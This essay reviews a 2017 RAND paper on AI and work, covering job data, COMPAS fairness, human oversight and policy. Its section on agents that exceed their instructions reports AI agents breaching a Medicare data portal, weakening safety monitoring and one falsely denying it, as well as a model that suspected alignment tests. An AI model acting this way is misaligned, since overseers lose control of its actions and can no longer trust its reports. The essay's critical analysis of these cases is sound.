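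Some later frameworks include risk. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* uses a grid of ambiguity against risk. Ambiguity resembles RAND's chaos, but risk replaces response time. This seems an improvement for office work, where a language model is nearly always fast enough and an employer's main worry is a costly error. Response time still matters where nobody has time to check the machine before it acts, as in a moving car.

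Radiology, one of the paper's examples of work that artificial agents could increasingly do, shows the effect of these omissions. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI has since become good at parts of the job. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors using AI to screen for breast cancer found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings.

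But the United States did not need fewer radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and that average pay had risen by 48 percent in ten years. Most approved AI systems look for one or a few conditions, and insurers may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time reading images. Faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans, much as banks hired tellers when branches became cheaper.

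### Fewer openings for the young

Large-scale replacement of workers by AI should show up in payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

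The 19 percent is a difference between two groups of young workers, not a fall in the number of jobs. An earlier version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from November 2025, put the relative decline at 16 percent after accounting for firm-wide changes. That makes it less likely that young people in exposed jobs just worked for firms that were having a bad year. The result also held after excluding technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than to help with it. But this was not an experiment, and something else could have affected the same jobs, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in the year ChatGPT appeared.

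Employers describe a similar pattern. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use its Claude models and heard of few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical. According to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, an Irish government report also found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

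In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not discernibly fallen. This is compatible with the American result. Dismissing a permanent employee is difficult in France, so a cautious firm is likely to stop hiring first, and total employment changes slowly when only new hiring falls. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that it is too early to determine the overall effect, and that some firms use AI as a cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

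Statistics Canada was more doubtful and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young people in general. The American study controls for such weakness by comparing more and less exposed jobs, so the two countries may really differ.

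Studies may also differ because researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* gives the example of clerical jobs, several of which rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. If one study counts these jobs as exposed and another does not, the two are comparing different workers.

The grid doesn't account for age, but age matters a great deal in these results. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) offers a possible explanation. If machines take over the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. Junior lawyers and programmers have traditionally done the simpler tasks, so AI could close off entry to a profession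 while its senior members do well, even if the grid places that occupation correctly.

Osoba and Welser expected automation to move beyond factories into office work that requires more education. Other RAND research supports this. Researchers compared about 18,000 descriptions of work tasks with technology patents for RAND's *Rage Against the Machine?*, and RAND (2023) reported that AI had shifted exposure toward better-educated and better-paid occupations. However, patents describe what inventors hope to do, so they don't establish that employers have bought the technology.

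The paper's broader warning of rapid disruption has not come true for employment as a whole. Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides expert opinion into the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about ten years, the "patient", who expect change to take decades, and the "excited", who expect more new work than losses. The figures up to 2026 best fit the patient view. The alarmed view could still prove right, because most of its ten years are still to come and AI agents that can work for a day at a time are very new.

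### Losing skills

Osoba and Welser also worried about deskilling. When a machine does part of a job, employers need fewer people with that skill, so workers stop learning it. They were unsure how much this mattered, since the division of labor has long had a similar effect.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a more direct kind of skill loss at four centers in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the centers introduced AI and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so they had already learned the skill. They may have grown used to waiting for the computer to point something out. But the study compared two periods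 without assigning doctors at random, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

The decline in junior hiring is closer to what the 2017 paper described. In a November 2026 RAND commentary, *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price warned that training and careers could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. A country could then lack people for essential work. A hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have been short of them by 2025, because the training takes years and doctors were still needed to work with the machines.

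## Automated decisions and the policy recommendations

Osoba and Welser ended the 2017 paper with advice on AI expertise in government, oversight of automated decisions, support for displaced workers and competition with other countries. The advice on expertise was the least controversial. An official with nobody to ask about AI can hardly judge what a supplier is selling or tell when a system has gone wrong.

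### Expertise in government

In 2023, the Biden administration founded a small office for this work, the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to a web page from NIST, its parent institute, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models.

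Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that no company or other agency is legally required to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. When the Commerce Department blocked two advanced Anthropic models that summer, the center had apparently tested at least one of them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

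By November the center still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the center in law, and Transformer adds that the bill would raise its funding to $20 million. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it had not been released by September, so outside experts could not judge it.

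RAND's researchers have repeated the 2017 advice. *How to Actually Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge* (2020), a RAND commentary in War on the Rocks, called the government "unwilling or unable" to do what was needed to hire and keep the best people. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, again recommended more AI expertise in government, this time to prepare for attacks that AI systems plan and carry out. Pay is part of the problem. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in private companies. To get around this, the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a reserve of outside experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis.

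More hiring would help, but it would not have changed the decision on Anthropic's models. The government had people who understood those models but gave them little say.

### A risk score in court

Osoba and Welser feared errors in automated decisions about defense, policing and criminal justice, and thought automation bias would make people slow to notice them. Their main example from the courts was COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They treated its racial bias as established, but its developer, Northpointe, disputed that the program was biased.

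Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica made the charge in *Machine Bias* (2016). They compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion. The company looked instead at the share of people with high scores who went on to reoffend. This share was about the same for Black and white defendants, so a judge could interpret a high score the same way regardless of the defendant's race.

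Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how their numbers are related:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false alarm rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as high risk. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and p is the share of the whole group who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

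Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend, and the score misses 40 percent of reoffenders. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
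| False alarm rate | 40% | about 17% |

A harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in Group B, even though a high score is equally reliable in both groups. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have passed both tests.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate: a given score means the same chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group. The proof doesn't depend on who or what produces the score, so a judge who estimates risk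 without a computer faces the same conflict.

The proofs don't settle which kind of fairness a court should prefer. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's. There is a good case for giving false alarms more weight in a criminal court, where harmless people can lose their freedom because of them. The data may also be biased, because they record only who was caught. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, the true gap in reoffending rates may be smaller than the recorded one.

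The 2017 paper was too quick to call the matter settled. It could more safely have said that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants, which nobody disputes, and that it made a lot of them. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time. People recruited online, who saw only a few facts about each defendant, were right 67 percent of the time when the researchers pooled their answers.

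### Lists, audits and people in the loop

Osoba and Welser advised governments to list where they depend on AI, disclose its use, have people audit it, and prepare fallback procedures for when it fails. For critical uses, they wanted a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve a decision before it takes effect.

The US government now has a list of its uses of AI, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces to a 2020 executive order from Trump's first term. The 2025 list has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice as many as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says that agencies had deployed or were piloting about half of them.

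The list is weakest in the areas of greatest concern in the 2017 paper. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB, the White House budget office, asks agencies to certify their use of ordinary commercial AI products, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department withheld some information from its list, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50 in a year, and nine of them, including facial recognition, are "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum safety practices. Even the civilian lists had gaps at first. In an earlier review, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told 15 agencies to complete or correct theirs.

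A list of tools also doesn't quite do what Osoba and Welser asked for, because it shows the public that an agency uses a program but not whether the agency could still do its job if the program failed. Their worry about fallback procedures looks more pressing now than in 2017. Jackson argues that accidents will become routine as organizations put AI agents into complicated systems, so countries that recover quickly may gain more from AI than countries that adopt it first. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing such agents.

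Agencies also have room to decide which AI uses count as high-impact, and FedScoop found large differences in what they disclosed. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A month later, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its uses better, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

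Putting a person in the loop costs money, a point the 2017 paper did not dwell on. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called the practice untenable because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight may also achieve little. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking expected of them. He thought the policies could make matters worse by making bad systems look safe.

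Police use of facial recognition is a clear example of automation bias, much as Osoba and Welser described it. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a computer's match as a lead and not as proof. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after such matches. A person was involved in the decision every time, but the Post found that police had often skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi.

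People can also trust a machine too little. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the scores changed the judges' decisions at first, but the judges gradually went back to their old habits. If judges ignore a score, its errors do less harm, but the court gets no benefit from it.

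The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to what the 2017 paper recommended. It names automation bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be aware of it. Two people must separately confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Since February 2025 the Act has banned predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and it has limited live facial recognition by police to a few serious purposes.

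The Act's bans are in force, but much of the oversight has been delayed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include many used by police and courts, until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not apply to military systems.

### Weapons and surveillance

The Pentagon's 2012 rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

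Anthropic wanted firmer limits and asked the government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel declaration, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

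Osoba and Welser assumed that the government would insist on human control, but in this dispute a supplier insisted on it and the government objected. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the judges in the majority accepted this. That argument fits the 2017 paper, since a military that relies on a model its maker can alter has a dependence worth listing as a risk.

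Keeping a human in the loop may be only a formality in war and offer little protection. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing sources, reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that analysts examine each target independently.

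### Agents that exceed their instructions

Osoba and Welser wanted people to do the audits because they doubted that AI could be relied on to correct AI's faults. Their doubt now looks too pessimistic for work that is easy to check. In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize computer code written by AI. The model caught more errors than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many errors as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

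Their doubt is better supported when the fault is in how a model behaves. Anthropic has built monitors for its products on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Human audits also have trouble with such faults. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same month that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the auditor learns less about how it behaves the rest of the time.

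The 2017 paper discussed systems that give wrong answers, such as a risk score that is too high, but not systems that take actions nobody asked for. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The magazine Information Age reported that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

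Four days after that count, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, ABC News reported. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Requiring a person to approve each decision would not have prevented these incidents unless the rule covered every small step an agent takes, which would leave little point in having an agent. It makes more sense to limit what an agent can access, for instance by withholding passwords it does not need, and to keep the monitoring where the agent cannot alter it. The false denial also means that an auditor needs records of what an agent did and cannot depend on the agent's own report. Osoba and Welser's advice on audits is still good, but they were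 thinking of auditors who check for mistakes, and auditors of agents also have to allow for being deceived.

### Basic income

Osoba and Welser urged policymakers to be open to new safety nets for workers who lose their jobs to AI. One option was a basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. There was little good American evidence on the idea at the time.

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income ran from 2020 to 2023. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that received much of its money from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were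 two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less. They did not move into better jobs. A companion study found that they felt less stress in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped the money would help people train for better work, but they also contradict the fear that people would stop working. They do not settle the question in the 2017 paper. The participants were poor people in an ordinary job market who knew the money would stop after three years, and few had lost a job to a machine. A permanent payment to everyone could also affect prices and wages, for example, in ways that no trial of this size can measure.

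American policy has moved the other way. A July 2025 law requires many adults without young children to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, from 2027 at the latest. It also extended the work requirements for food assistance to people as old as 64. Several states have banned their cities from running basic income programs. AI has not caused a general loss of jobs so far, so a new safety net would still be a precaution. But rules that tie help to work would be a poor fit if many people could not find jobs.

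### Competition with China

Osoba and Welser told American policymakers to stop assuming that the country would stay ahead in AI. They wanted public investment on the scale of the race to the moon and an immigration policy that favored skilled people. They warned that the United States had already ceded its dominance in high-performance computing.

That was fair when they wrote it. In November 2017 the two fastest machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, were Chinese, and the fastest American one was fifth. But an American machine took first place in June 2018, and by November 2025 the United States had the top three. The ranking is less informative now because China no longer enters its newest machines. The American lead in AI computing is large. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent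 of the computing power in their data and China 15 percent, though the data cover only a minority of the world's AI machines.

The gap between the countries' models is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. China is ahead in models that anyone can download and run. The advice not to assume lasting superiority was therefore sound, even though the United States has so far kept its lead.

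Americans and Chinese disagree about how China narrowed the gap in AI models. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials have reportedly defended this as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, a lead in models is hard to keep, because a company that sells access to its model also gives rivals outputs to train on. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, advise Washington to plan now for several possible crises, since nobody knows how the technology will develop.

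Investment in AI has reached the scale of the moon race, but companies have supplied most of it. The Apollo program cost about $26 billion at the time, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, most of it on data centers and equipment for AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) put private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. These figures leave out the Chinese state's large investment funds. American federal spending on AI research outside defense has been around $3 billion a year. In 2021, a commission appointed by Congress called for $32 billion a year by 2026.

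Osoba and Welser did not foresee how much companies would fund. Companies have bought the computing power that Osoba and Welser wanted, but they have less reason to fund work that brings no revenue, such as independent safety testing. The $10 million for the Commerce Department's center is very small compared with what companies spend.

The U.S. government has mostly done the opposite of what the paper recommended on immigration. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, for workers outside the country. Universities and new companies can rarely afford this fee. For 2026, the government also replaced the random lottery for these visas with one that favors better-paid jobs. This is closer to the paper's advice, although young researchers are often not well paid yet.

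American AI depends heavily on foreigners. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degree in China than in America. The *AI Index Report* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Much of that fall came before the new fee, so visa policy in 2025 cannot fully explain it. China's universities and companies have also become more attractive to people who would once have left.
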